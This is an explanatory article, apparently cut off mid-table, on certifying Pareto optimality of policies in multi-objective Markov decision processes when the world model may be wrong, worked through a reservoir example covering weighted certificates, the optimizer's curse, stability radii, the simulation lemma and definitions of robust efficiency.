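# Pareto optimality certificates when the world model may be wrong

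## What does a certificate of Pareto optimality claim, and about which world?

A policy is Pareto optimal, or efficient, if no other available policy would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. An inefficient policy is therefore wasteful. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto proposed the idea around the end of the nineteenth century, and economists, engineers and planners still use it as a minimum requirement for joint decisions. The requirement is weak, because a policy that gives one person everything can be efficient, and two efficient policies can differ greatly in who gains.

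Whether a policy is Pareto optimal depends on its future outcomes, so someone has to calculate them in a world model, a mathematical description of what happens when people or machines follow the policy. The calculation can be long, and the parties may not trust whoever did it. A certificate of Pareto optimality is an object, often just a list of numbers, that lets anyone confirm that the policy is Pareto optimal in the model without repeating the whole calculation. But if the model is wrong, the certificate can pass every check even though all the parties would prefer a different policy.

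### Policies, world models and values

The standard world model in planning theory is the Markov decision process (MDP). Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, list its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), rewards, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. For a reservoir that serves a town and downstream farmers, the state could be the water level at the start of the month and the action the amount of water to release. The transition probabilities would then combine the release with the chance of rain. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next level depend only on the current level and release.

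A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies look only at the current state ("release a lot when the reservoir is over 80% full"); others also take account of the date or the past, or choose by lot. The value of a policy to party i is the total reward that party can expect from following it, with each later step discounted once more:

V_i(π) = E[ r_i(1) + γ r_i(2) + γ² r_i(3) + … ]

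With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 received two steps from now counts as 8.1. The farmers and the town have different rewards, so each policy has a list of values, one per party.

Pareto efficiency can be defined without agreement on how to weight the values on the list, whereas merging them into a single number (scalarization) requires weights. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton holds that anything we mean by goals can be treated as maximising the expected sum of one reward signal. Roijers and colleagues reply that even where such a merger is possible in principle, it can be infeasible when the planning has to happen. Their examples include decisions made by a committee or legislature whose members have different agendas and so disagree about the weights.

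### Domination and efficiency

One policy dominates another, in a given model, if it is at least as good for every party and better for at least one. A policy is efficient in that model if no available policy dominates it, and weakly efficient if no available policy is strictly better for every party. Every efficient policy is weakly efficient, but a weakly efficient policy may not be efficient. For example, a policy that gives two parties (7, 3) dominates one that gives them (7, 2), but the first party is no better off, so (7, 2) may still be weakly efficient.

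Suppose the farmers (party 1) and the town (party 2) can choose among five release policies, with invented values. S is the status quo. M0 is the nominal model, which their engineers used for the calculations, and M1 is another model of the same reservoir. The five rows are the only policies available, and the parties may not randomise between them.

| Policy | M0: party 1 | M0: party 2 | M1: party 1 | M1: party 2 |
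|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

A is efficient in M0 because none of the other four policies dominates it. B is better for the farmers (7 against 6) but worse for the town (3 against 6). D is better for the town but worse for the farmers, and C and S are worse for both. B and D are also efficient in M0, because no other policy gives the farmers as much as B or the town as much as D. C and S are not efficient, because A dominates both.

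### From a list of comparisons to a certificate

*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes a general notion of a certificate in computer science. A certifying algorithm returns its answer with a witness, and a simple checker program accepts the answer only if the witness proves it correct. One of the paper's examples is the extended Euclidean algorithm for greatest common divisors. Given 12 and 18, it returns 6 and the equation 6 = 18 − 12. Both numbers are divisible by 6, and the equation rules out a larger common divisor because any number that divides 12 and 18 must also divide their difference.

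Optimality claims need a checkable proof more than most claims do. Pandey (2026), in *The Refutation Gap*, points out that such a claim has two halves, "this object exists" and "nothing better exists", and that only the first comes with something to inspect. He studied the smallest circuits of XOR gates that compute given matrices. For 121 results, anyone could run the circuit, but the only evidence that no smaller one existed was a solver's output, with no proof. He later certified all 121. An independent checker verified proofs for 111, and a simple counting bound settled the other 10. The median proof was 1.1 megabytes, and checking took 1.9 times as long as solving.

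A claim of efficiency splits in the same way. Confirming that A yields (6, 6) in M0 requires evaluating only A, but confirming that nothing dominates A requires accounting for every other policy. This is easy with five policies, but an MDP with 20 states and 4 actions in each has 4²⁰, about 1.1 trillion, deterministic policies that depend only on the current state.

Weights solve this problem in the simplest case. Give party 1 a weight of 0.6 and party 2 a weight of 0.4, and score each policy in M0 by its weighted sum. A scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 6 = 6. B scores 4.2 + 1.2 = 5.4, D scores 1.8 + 3.6 = 5.4, C scores 5 and S scores 4. A comes first, and this alone proves A efficient. If some policy dominated A, it would be at least as good for both parties and better for one, so with positive weights its score would have to be higher than 6. No score is. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost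 Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) contains the same argument for any scoring rule that strictly improves whenever one party gains and no other loses, linear or otherwise. (The paper minimises costs, so its inequalities point the other way.)

The weights are a device for the proof, so they need not be fair, and the parties need not accept them as a statement of who matters more. Any weight on party 1 between 0.5 and 0.75, with the remainder on party 2, would work for A; below 0.5 D overtakes it, and above 0.75 B does. Both weights must be positive, because a top score with some weights at zero proves only weak efficiency. With weights (1, 0), for example, the score leaves out the town, so a policy worth (7, 2) would tie with B for first place although B dominates it.

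With trillions of policies, computing every score is out of the question, so the certificate has to contain something more than weights. Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, worked out what to add. Part of their motive was that the tools people use to verify probabilistic models have turned out to contain bugs. In their basic setting, a party's value is the probability of reaching a set of target states that the party cares about, and reaching a target ends the run. The certificate consists of a weight w_i for each party and a number x(s) for each state s, and the checker tests one inequality for each state s and action a:

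x(s) ≥ Σ_i w_i · P(next state is a target of party i | s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′)

Here s′ ranges over the non-final states. The value x(s) must be at least the weighted chance of hitting a target immediately plus the expected bound at the next state. Applying these inequalities at each step of a run shows that x at the starting state is an upper bound on the weighted score of every policy, including those that randomise or remember the past. The final test is that x at the starting state must not exceed the weighted score of the policy under examination. If the test passes, the policy is weakly efficient, meaning no other policy is strictly better for all parties, since its weighted score would exceed the bound. If all the weights are positive, the same reasoning gives full efficiency. For two parties and the MDP with 20 states and 4 actions, the certificate is 22 numbers and the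 check is 81 inequalities.

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives a one-state example that can be checked by hand. One action reaches target 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches target 2. Another reaches target 2 with probability 0.8 and never reaches target 1. A third reaches each target with probability 0.5. To certify the third action, take weights (0.5, 0.5) and x = 0.5. The three inequalities, 0.5 ≥ 0.3, 0.5 ≥ 0.4 and 0.5 ≥ 0.5, all hold. The final test also passes because x equals the third action's weighted score of 0.5, so the third action is efficient.

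The construction uses duality in linear programming, the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints. Every linear programme has a companion problem, its dual, whose solutions bound the original's optimum from above if the original is a maximisation and from below if it is a minimisation. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) defines a certificate of optimality as a solution of the dual whose value matches the optimum. Baier and colleagues note that a computer can find their certificates in polynomial time. Certifying one policy does not require computing the whole boundary of efficient values, which can be much harder. Etessami and colleagues constructed MDPs with n states and only two targets in which this boundary has at least n^(c log n) corners, for some constant c, which grows faster than any polynomial in n.

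Weights cannot certify every efficient policy, though. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example in which the same three actions are available at every step, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) for the two parties. If the only policies are to repeat one action forever, repeating the third is efficient. But whatever the weights, one of the other two policies scores at least 1.5 per step against its 1, so no weighted sum ranks it first. If the parties may toss a coin to choose between the other two policies, each party expects 1.5 per step, which dominates the third policy. Even without a coin, alternating between the first two actions dominates it when γ is above 0.5. Efficiency therefore depends on which policies are available, and a certificate should specify them along with the model. If the parties may randomise freely in a finite MDP, some set of positive weights certifies each policy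 that is still efficient.

### A proof about a model

The checker takes the transition probabilities as given and confirms only the arithmetic that uses them, so it cannot detect an error in the probabilities themselves. Pandey describes a small example of the same problem. His program built the matrices of a cipher called CLEFIA in the wrong form. The resulting circuits correctly implemented those wrong matrices, so his internal checks, which compared each circuit with the matrix supplied to them, could not reveal the mistake. He found it because his count of 134 gates disagreed with the published one. The corrected matrix gave 121.

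AI safety has a well-developed account of guarantees that hold relative to a model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that safety-critical AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees built from three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides assurance, ideally a proof certificate, that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. Formally, a specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, the verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the number falls in a permitted range. The paper answers the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that any safety strategy rests on assumptions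 about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

An efficiency certificate fits this format. The specification can assign 1 to a policy and a model if no available policy dominates that policy in that model, and 0 otherwise. The weights and bounds are then the proof that a verifier checks, and the result, like a safety guarantee, holds relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect certificates to help stakeholders coordinate, as verification does in nuclear treaties, because the parties can check a proof without much trust in one another. Parties negotiating over a shared policy would obviously want a proof that they have not missed a joint gain. They would also have to agree on the model, which checking the proof does not settle.

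If the parties doubt the nominal model, they can write down all the models they regard as possible. This collection is the uncertainty set, U, and its members are also called scenarios. In planning theory, the idea takes the form of a robust MDP, which is an ordinary MDP with a set of possible transition functions instead of a single one. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces robust MDPs to work by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, both from 2005. If the engineers know only that the chance of a wet month lies between 0.3 and 0.5, U contains one ordinary MDP for each number in that range. The world model of Dalrymple and colleagues also allows for this kind of uncertainty, since it may return a set of probability distributions instead of just one.

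A set of this kind can be infinite, or as small as U = {M0, M1} in the reservoir example. In M1, policy A gives each party 3 and policy C gives each party 4, so C dominates A, but the weights (0.6, 0.4) still prove that A is efficient in M0.

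## How can a certified policy be dominated in reality, and how much model error does it take?

If M1 is the true model of the reservoir, both parties do worse under the certified policy A than under C, so C dominates A. D also dominates A, since it gives the farmers 9 instead of 3 and the town the same 3. The table lists how much M0 overestimates the value of each policy (its value in M0 minus its value in M1).

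| Policy | Farmers (party 1) | Town (party 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +3 |
| B | +5 | −3 |
| C | +1 | +1 |
| D | −6 | +6 |
| S | +1 | +1 |

M0 overestimates C as well, but by less than it overestimates A, and the difference of 2 is enough to reverse A's lead of 1. For each party separately, the effect of switching from A to another policy π is:

true gain = predicted gain + overestimate of A − overestimate of π

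For C this is −1 + 3 − 1 = 1 for each party. For D it is −3 + 3 + 6 = 6 for the farmers and 3 + 3 − 6 = 0 for the town. If M0 overestimated every policy by the same amount, however large, the last two terms would cancel and A would still be efficient. So a model can be badly wrong about how much the parties will receive and still be right about which policies dominate others.

### Overvalued, undervalued and missing policies

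M1 combines several errors, so it helps to look at one alone. Suppose M0 is right about everything except A, which is really worth (3, 3). Then all four other policies dominate A, including the status quo S, so the parties would have done better to leave the reservoir alone. They can at least discover this, because A will deliver less than the engineers predicted.

Now suppose M0 is right about A but wrong about C, which is really worth (7, 7) because its steady releases keep silt out of the canals, an effect the model omits. C dominates A, but the parties could follow A for years without noticing, since A gives each of them the 6 they expected. They would have to try C or study silt to find the error. Errors like this tend to last because most records of how a reservoir behaves come from policies people have already followed.

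The model may also omit a better policy because nobody has thought of it. M0 could be right about all five policies and still omit a sixth that would give both parties 7, in which the town pays to line the farmers' canals. In the MDP certificate of Baier and colleagues, a missing action means a missing inequality for each state, and a checker that receives only the other inequalities cannot detect the omission.

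Planners sometimes leave policies out on purpose. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that policies which use only the current state and never randomise are the easiest to carry out and explain, and that a doctor, for example, may find it hard to justify a treatment chosen by lot. In a finite MDP with a single reward, one of these policies is always optimal, so planners lose nothing by keeping to them, but with several parties they can lose a lot. In M1, a lottery that picks D with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6 gives each party 4.8 on average, which is better than either A or C.

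### Why the chosen policy is likely to be an overvalued one

Planners certify policies that they found by searching for ones that look good in the model, and a policy can look good because it is good or because the model overestimates it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this selection alone makes the chosen option turn out worse than estimated on average, even if the estimates are unbiased.

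In their simplest example, several options each have a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then picks the option with the highest estimate. The winning estimate is too high by 0.85 on average with three options and by 1.54 with ten. The same calculation, which averages the largest of n standard normal draws, gives 2.51 for 100 options and 3.24 for 1,000. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options, but planning problems have a great many options.

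Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that, for any unbiased estimates, the bias in the chosen option's estimate is never negative. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds the best option's true value. The best option's excess averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and the identity of the best option does not depend on the errors. So the chosen option's excess averages zero or more.

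The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the value of the chosen option by 0.54 on average. (Smith and Winkler printed 0.22 in the 2006 paper and attributed the mistake to their simulation in a 2007 correction.) When neighbouring options are 3 apart, the average overestimate is only 0.07.

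This effect also weakens when the estimates share errors. Smith and Winkler consider two options of equal value, where each estimate is too high or too low by the same fixed amount with equal chance. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen option is overrated by half that amount on average. If the two estimates always err in the same direction, the average excess is zero. Policies computed in one world model share many errors, since every release policy for the reservoir uses the same chance of rain, so the figures for independent errors probably overstate the problem. The harmful errors are those that affect one policy much more than the others, such as a wrong guess about a canal that only A would use.

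Domination becomes easier to miss with several parties. Suppose C is truly better than A by 1 for every party, and each estimate of a policy's value to a party has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. With one party, A looks better than C 24% of the time. But C appears to dominate A only if it looks better for every party, so the domination doesn't show up in the model 42% of the time with two parties and 94% of the time with ten. Anyone choosing among the policies that look efficient will therefore have more dominated ones to choose from as the number of parties grows.

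Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior expectation. If the engineers expected policies like A to be worth about 4 to each party, and trust that expectation as much as their calculation of 6, the combined estimate is 5. If they are sure about C's value of 5, A and C are now tied. Ben-Haim objects that the analyst must supply probability distributions for the true values and the errors, and may have no good source for them. This objection is serious for a new policy, where there is little experience to build a prior from.

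### Have learned policies exploited model errors?

Reinforcement learning systems often learn the world model from data, then train a policy or search for a plan inside it. *World Models* (2026), a survey, calls it model exploitation when a policy adapts to flaws in the learned model instead of to the true environment. It describes methods that follow the model's gradients (the directions in which a small change to the plan raises the predicted reward) as efficient but more vulnerable to model errors. *WoVR* (2026), which is about robot policies, identifies the central difficulty as prediction errors that accumulate over long simulated runs.

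Recent measurements show a milder problem than these warnings suggest. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners by their optimism, the return a planner predicted for its plan minus the discounted return it then received. Some planners sampled many action sequences, one used gradients alone, and one combined gradients with sampling. The gradient-only planner had the highest optimism when the planners looked 20 or 30 steps ahead. The combined planner stayed within the range of the sampling planners at 10 and 20 steps and was 0.02 above that range at 30. At 30 steps, it differed from the individual sampling planners by 0.02 to 0.05, and the confidence intervals for all of these differences included zero.

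*Dream-MPC* (2026) made a similar comparison on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task in which a two-jointed pendulum has to swing itself upright. Across three training runs with ten test episodes each, actual and predicted returns differed only slightly. The paper suggests this is because the prediction horizon is short and the planner replans at every step, which lets it correct for errors.

Neither result does much to support a certificate of efficiency. The certificate covers the whole discounted future, but these planners predicted at most a few dozen steps before relying on an estimate of what follows. Comparing predicted with received return also shows only whether the planner overvalued the plan it carried out. A planner could predict that plan's return perfectly and still have missed a much better plan.

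### How much error an exact certificate tolerates

A policy's stability radius is the largest error for which it stays efficient. Suppose first that the parties in the reservoir example may not randomise, and that each value in M0 may independently be wrong by up to some amount. A rival dominates A only if A no longer leads it for any party. A's largest lead is 3 over B (for the town), 1 over C (for both parties), 3 over D (for the farmers) and 2 over S (for both parties).

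If every value is wrong by less than 0.5, any lead A has shrinks by less than 1, even if A's value is too high and the rival's is too low. A therefore still leads every rival for at least one party, and no rival dominates it. With errors of exactly 0.5, A and C could both be worth (5.5, 5.5), a tie. With any larger error, C could dominate A. So the radius is 0.5, half of the smallest of the four leads.

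If the parties may randomise, A has more rivals and the radius is smaller. In M0, the weights (0.6, 0.4) put A 0.6 ahead of its nearest rivals, B and D. Errors below 0.3 change each policy's score by less than 0.3, so A stays in first place. A lottery's score is the average of the scores of the policies in it, so no lottery can overtake A either. Since A has the highest score and the weights are positive, A is still efficient.

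The radius is exactly 0.3, so no other certificate could guarantee a larger one. If A is 0.3 lower in both values, at (5.7, 5.7), and B and D are 0.3 higher, at (7.3, 3.3) and (3.3, 9.3), then a lottery with probability 0.6 on B and 0.4 on D gives exactly (5.7, 5.7). With any larger errors of this kind, the lottery dominates A. The proof depends on the choice of weights. With (0.55, 0.45), A's margin over D is only 0.3, and the same argument would guarantee a radius of just 0.15. In percentage terms, A stays undominated if every value is wrong by less than about 5% with randomising (0.6 divided by 11.4) or about 9% without it (1 divided by 11).

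### What linear programming proves about the radius

This kind of question has a long history in multi-objective linear programming, where one chooses a list of numbers x, under linear constraints, to do well on several linear objectives at once. The objectives' coefficients form a matrix with a row for each objective and a column for each entry of x. If the parties may randomise, the reservoir problem has this form, where the entries of x are the probabilities of the five policies and the matrix holds the policies' values in M0.

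Bitran (1979), in *Linear Multiple Objective Problems with Interval Coefficients*, asked which points stay efficient when each coefficient may lie anywhere in a given interval. Coefficients often come from decision makers' judgement or analysts' regressions, and he thought people would be more comfortable giving a range than a single number. The intervals allow infinitely many coefficient matrices, but Bitran proved that it is enough to check those in which each column is entirely at its upper bounds or entirely at its lower bounds.

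This is because a rival to x raises some of its entries and lowers others. The matrix that most favours the rival sets the columns of the raised entries to their upper bounds and the columns of the lowered entries to their lower bounds. With n columns there can be 2ⁿ such matrices, or 32 for five policies. Only one of them matters for A, because any move away from using A with certainty lowers A's probability and raises others, so it was enough above to lower A's column and raise all the others.

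Hladík's *Additive and multiplicative tolerance in multiobjective linear programming* gives a single linear programme that finds a safe radius for any efficient corner point by choosing the weights and the tolerance together. For the reservoir it returns the weights (0.6, 0.4) and the tolerance 0.3. The tolerance is safe but may be smaller than the policy's true radius, because the method looks for one set of weights, the certificate, that works for every error within the tolerance. A point may stay efficient under larger errors if the weights that prove it can change with the errors. In Hladík's example with two objectives and two variables, the programme gives about 0.716, while the true limit is 0.875.

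Finding the exact limit is harder. Hladík and Sitarz (2013), in *Maximal and supremal tolerances in multiobjective linear programming*, find it by solving a separate problem for each pattern of raised and lowered entries, of which there are up to 2ⁿ. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method for all cases. They found that an error equal to the limit may not be safe. In the example with 0.875, the point stays efficient under any smaller error, but an error of exactly 0.875 in the worst direction lets another point match it on one objective and beat it on the other.

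Hladík (2012), in *Complexity of necessary efficiency in interval linear programming and multiobjective linear programming*, proved that checking whether a point is efficient for all the coefficients in given intervals is co-NP-complete, even with only one objective. If a point fails the check, one matrix from the intervals for which it is inefficient is a short proof of that, but there is in general no short proof that a point passes unless NP = co-NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The check takes polynomial time in some special cases, such as when there is one objective and the point is a non-degenerate corner, where no more constraints bind than are needed to fix the point.

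*Robust aspects of solutions in deterministic multiple objective linear programming* (Georgiev, Luc and Pardalos, 2013) covers small errors in the coefficients and other changes, including adding or removing an objective. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a solution to be robust, and two formulae for its radius. Removing an objective corresponds to a party leaving the negotiation, and it can make an efficient policy inefficient. If the town leaves, B dominates A, because the farmers prefer B's 7 to A's 6. If a third party joins, A stays efficient whatever that party wants, because every rival is already worse than A for the farmers or the town.

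These theorems allow for errors in the objectives but take the constraints as exact, which limits their use for MDPs. An MDP can be written as a linear programme whose variables are the discounted frequencies with which a policy takes each action in each state. The rewards are the objective coefficients, and the transition probabilities appear in the constraints. The theorems therefore apply directly when the engineers misjudge how much the farmers value water, but not when they misjudge the probability of rain. Giving each policy its own column, as in the reservoir example, would avoid this problem, but even a small MDP has far too many policies for that.

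### The Pareto gap and a guarantee that degrades gradually

An exact certificate can also be fragile to errors that would do little harm. Suppose the reservoir example also has a policy A′ that copies A except when the water is almost at the top of the dam, and that A′ is worth (5.99, 5.99) in M0. The radius without randomising falls from 0.5 to 0.005, because a tiny error could put A′ ahead of A for both parties. But if that is the only error, neither party loses much by using A. Large MDPs have many such near-copies, since two policies can differ only in a single state that the system rarely reaches.

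It is more useful to ask how much the parties could be missing. The Pareto gap of a policy π in a model is the largest amount by which some other policy would improve every party at once:

gap(π) = max over π′ of min over i of [ V_i(π′) − V_i(π) ]

The maximum includes π itself, so the gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π is weakly efficient. In M1, switching from A to C gives each party 1 more, and switching to D gives the farmers 6 more and the town 0 more, so A's gap is 1 without randomising. The lottery between B and D raises it to 1.8.

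Now suppose that for every policy and every party, the value in the model is within δ of the true value. Then a policy π that is efficient in the model has a true Pareto gap of at most 2δ. To prove it, take any rival π′. Since π is efficient in the model, π′ is not strictly better for every party there, and so at least one party i values π′ no more than π in the model. For that party:

true value of π′ ≤ model value of π′ + δ ≤ model value of π + δ ≤ true value of π + 2δ

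So party i gains at most 2δ from the switch. Since the rival was arbitrary, no switch can improve every party by more than 2δ, which completes the proof. The argument uses only weak efficiency in the model. If the policy has a gap of g in the model, for instance because the planner stopped the search early, the same steps give a true gap of at most g + 2δ.

The guaranteed bound can be much larger than the actual loss. M0's largest error relative to M1 is 6, so 2δ is 12, while A's actual gap is 1 or 1.8. The proof covers the worst case, in which the model overrates π by δ and underrates its best rival by δ for the same party. If the model has the wrong chance of rain but this affects every policy's value equally, δ may be large and the gap may still be zero.

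Even when the Pareto gap is small, some parties may be missing large gains that would harm no one else. In M1, switching from A to D would give the farmers 6 more without hurting anyone, but it adds nothing to A's gap because the town gains nothing. A certificate with positive weights can limit these missed gains. If the weights add up to 1 and π has the highest weighted score in the model, the reasoning above, applied to the weighted scores, shows that the weighted sum of the parties' true gains from any switch is at most 2δ. If no party loses, party i therefore gains at most 2δ divided by its weight.

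For A the margin of 0.6 makes the limit tighter. If every value in M0 is wrong by at most 0.5, the weighted gain is at most 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A switch that leaves the town no worse off can then bring the farmers at most 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and one that leaves the farmers no worse off can bring the town at most 0.4/0.4 = 1. These limits give almost no protection to a party whose weight is close to zero, which is a reason to prefer balanced weights when several sets of weights would certify the same policy.

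### From wrong probabilities to wrong values

Engineers rarely know δ, but they are more likely to know roughly how accurate their transition probabilities are. The simulation lemma, which *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) credits to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh, converts that accuracy into δ. The L1 error for a state and action is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true ones, and e is the largest L1 error over all states and actions. If the model gives a wet month a chance of 0.40 and the true chance is 0.45, the L1 error is 0.05 for wet plus 0.05 for dry, or 0.1.

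*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma in a form that, for exact rewards between 0 and 1, gives:

δ = γe / (2(1 − γ)²)

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) outlines the proof, which splits the error in value into errors made at single steps. An L1 error of e moves at most e/2 of probability between next states. The values of two states differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), the discounted total of a reward of 1 at every step. One wrong step therefore changes the value by at most e/(2(1 − γ)), discounted once by γ because the next state comes one step later. The same error can happen at every step, and summing over the discounted steps multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ).

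With γ = 0.99, values run from 0 to 100. An error of e = 0.001 gives δ = 4.95, so a policy that is efficient in the model has a true Pareto gap of at most 9.9 points, which could be acceptable. An error of e = 0.01 gives a bound of 99, which is almost useless because no gap can exceed 100. Yet e = 0.01 is a small error, equivalent to a probability being off by half a percentage point.

The discount factor matters as much as the model's accuracy. As a share of the whole scale, 2δ equals γe/(1 − γ). With e = 0.01, this is 9% when γ = 0.9 and 99% when γ = 0.99.

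Part of the problem is the lemma itself. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the usual bound is quite loose, to the point of being empty at the discount factors that people often use, and proves a version that is as tight as possible. A simple argument shows how much there is to gain. Imagine the model and the true world running side by side under the same policy, with their random events matched as closely as the probabilities allow. At each step they separate with probability at most d = e/2. After t steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − d)ᵗ, and until they separate all the rewards are the same. After that the rewards differ by at most 1 per step. Adding up the discounted differences gives:

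δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d))

For γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01 this is 33.1, so the bound on the Pareto gap falls from 99 to 66. For e = 0.001 the bound falls only from 9.9 to 9.4.

Better mathematics cannot lower this bound much further, because a model error of this size can cause a large loss. Suppose a policy gives both parties a reward of 1 every month, and the model leaves out a 0.5% monthly chance that the main canal collapses for good, after which both receive nothing. Here e is 0.01. The policy is worth 100 to each party under the model, but its true value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995), or 66.9. A safer policy that gives both parties 0.99 every month for certain is worth 99. The risky policy is therefore better for both parties under the model, but in reality it is worse by 32 points for each.

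Ruling out such errors by counting would take a lot of data. Suppose the engineers estimate the chance of a wet month from past records, the true chance is 0.4 and the months are independent. To bring the standard error down to half a percentage point, which corresponds to e = 0.01, they need 9,600 months of records, or 800 years. For e = 0.001 they need 960,000 months, or 80,000 years. In practice, they have to rely mostly on physical knowledge or smoothness assumptions. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyses learned models under smoothness assumptions, which limit how sharply the model's predictions can change when the state changes a little. Its bound on the error in returns is tighter when the learned dynamics, rewards and policy change less sharply.

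Timor and colleagues also allow for errors in the reward model, and work out how to divide a limited data budget between learning the dynamics and learning the rewards. In the simulation lemma, a reward error of at most ε per step adds ε/(1 − γ) to δ. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that adds 1 point, while a transition error of the same size adds 49.5 in the usual bound. The transition error adds more because it can change all the later rewards, while a reward error affects only its own step. On these bounds, an engineer who can fund one more study should usually choose the hydrology.

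The version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* replaces the worst error anywhere with the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. Its constant is twice as large, but it can give a much smaller δ if the model is accurate for the states and actions the policy visits most. This helps to show that the model doesn't overvalue A, since the engineers can concentrate their measurements on the water levels and releases that A would use. But the 2δ result needs the same accuracy for every rival of A, including policies that would take the reservoir to levels that nobody has recorded.

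## What should "efficient" mean when several models are possible?

When the uncertainty set U contains several models, each policy has a list of the parties' values for each model. The table repeats the values from the reservoir example, with the farmers' value first in each pair, and adds the lowest value each party could get under each policy.

| Policy | M0 | M1 | Each party's lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
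| A | (6, 6) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| B | (7, 3) | (2, 6) | (2, 3) |
| C | (5, 5) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| D | (3, 9) | (9, 3) | (3, 3) |
| S | (4, 4) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |

Robust optimisation plans for uncertain data without assigning probabilities, usually by judging each option by its worst case. This works well for a single party. If only the farmers mattered, C would be the best choice, because it gives them at least 4 and every other policy could leave them with 3 or less.

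With two parties, a policy may have no single worst case. Policy A has one, because both parties do worse in M1 than in M0. But under policy D the farmers do worse in M0 and the town does worse in M1. Weighting the parties' outcomes gives D a worst case, but which model that is depends on the weights. With 0.6 on the farmers and 0.4 on the town, D scores 5.4 in M0 and 6.6 in M1, so M0 is worse. Swapping the weights swaps the scores, so M1 is worse. Bokrantz and Fredriksson (2017), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for Pareto efficiency in robust multiobjective optimization*, point out that a worst case is undefined until someone sets priorities among the objectives, and that setting them removes the multi-objective part of the problem.

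They also describe how earlier researchers avoided this difficulty, for example by averaging each objective over a neighbourhood of the solution. We could similarly average over the two reservoir models. With equal weight on M0 and M1, D is worth (6, 6), A, B and C are each worth (4.5, 4.5), and S is worth (3.5, 3.5), so D dominates everything else. But averaging requires a probability for each model, and U does not include any. The definitions below don't use probabilities, and they differ on which of A, B, C and D count as efficient.

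### Efficient in some model, or in every model

The simplest approach is to test efficiency in each model separately. A policy is flimsily robust efficient if it is efficient in at least one model of U, and highly robust efficient if it is efficient in all of them. The efficient policies are A, B and D in M0, and B, C and D in M1. So A, B, C and D are flimsily robust efficient, and B and D are highly robust efficient.

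Bitran's 1979 results on interval coefficients concerned highly robust efficiency before it had that name, with U as the set of all coefficient matrices within the intervals. A policy's stability radius is the largest error for which the policy remains highly robust efficient. If U contains the true model, a highly robust efficient policy is efficient in reality, which none of the other notions in this section guarantees.

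However, there may be no highly robust efficient policy. With a single party, the policy would have to be optimal in every model. The farmers' best policy is B in M0 and D in M1, so if only they mattered, no policy would qualify. Extra parties make it easier to qualify, because a rival policy has to satisfy more of them. A highly robust efficient policy is certain to exist if one party, such as an environmental agency, has the same values in every model and a single favourite policy. That favourite is highly robust efficient because any switch away from it would hurt the agency in every model, but it could still be terrible for the farmers and the town.

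The conclusion about B depends on U having no models between M0 and M1. Suppose the two models differ only in their rewards, and rewards halfway between them are also possible. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, so each policy's values are then halfway between its values in M0 and M1. B's values are (4.5, 4.5) and D's are (6, 6), so D dominates B. D also dominates B whenever the rewards lie between 36% and 67% of the way from M0 to M1, and D remains efficient over the whole range from M0 to M1. Engineers who test only M0 and M1 would therefore wrongly certify B.

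Testing each model separately also ignores how much a policy gains or loses. Imagine another reservoir that has just two policies, P and Q:

| Policy | M0 | M1 |
|---|---|---|
| P | (9, 5) | (5, 6) |
| Q | (2, 6) | (6, 1) |

P and Q are both highly robust efficient. In M0, Q is better for the town by 1 but worse for the farmers by 7. In M1, Q is better for the farmers by 1 but worse for the town by 5. Almost any planner would choose P, but the definition does not distinguish between them.

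Flimsily robust efficiency can also exclude the policy that a planner would want. Suppose a third reservoir has the following three policies:

| Policy | M0 | M1 |
|---|---|---|
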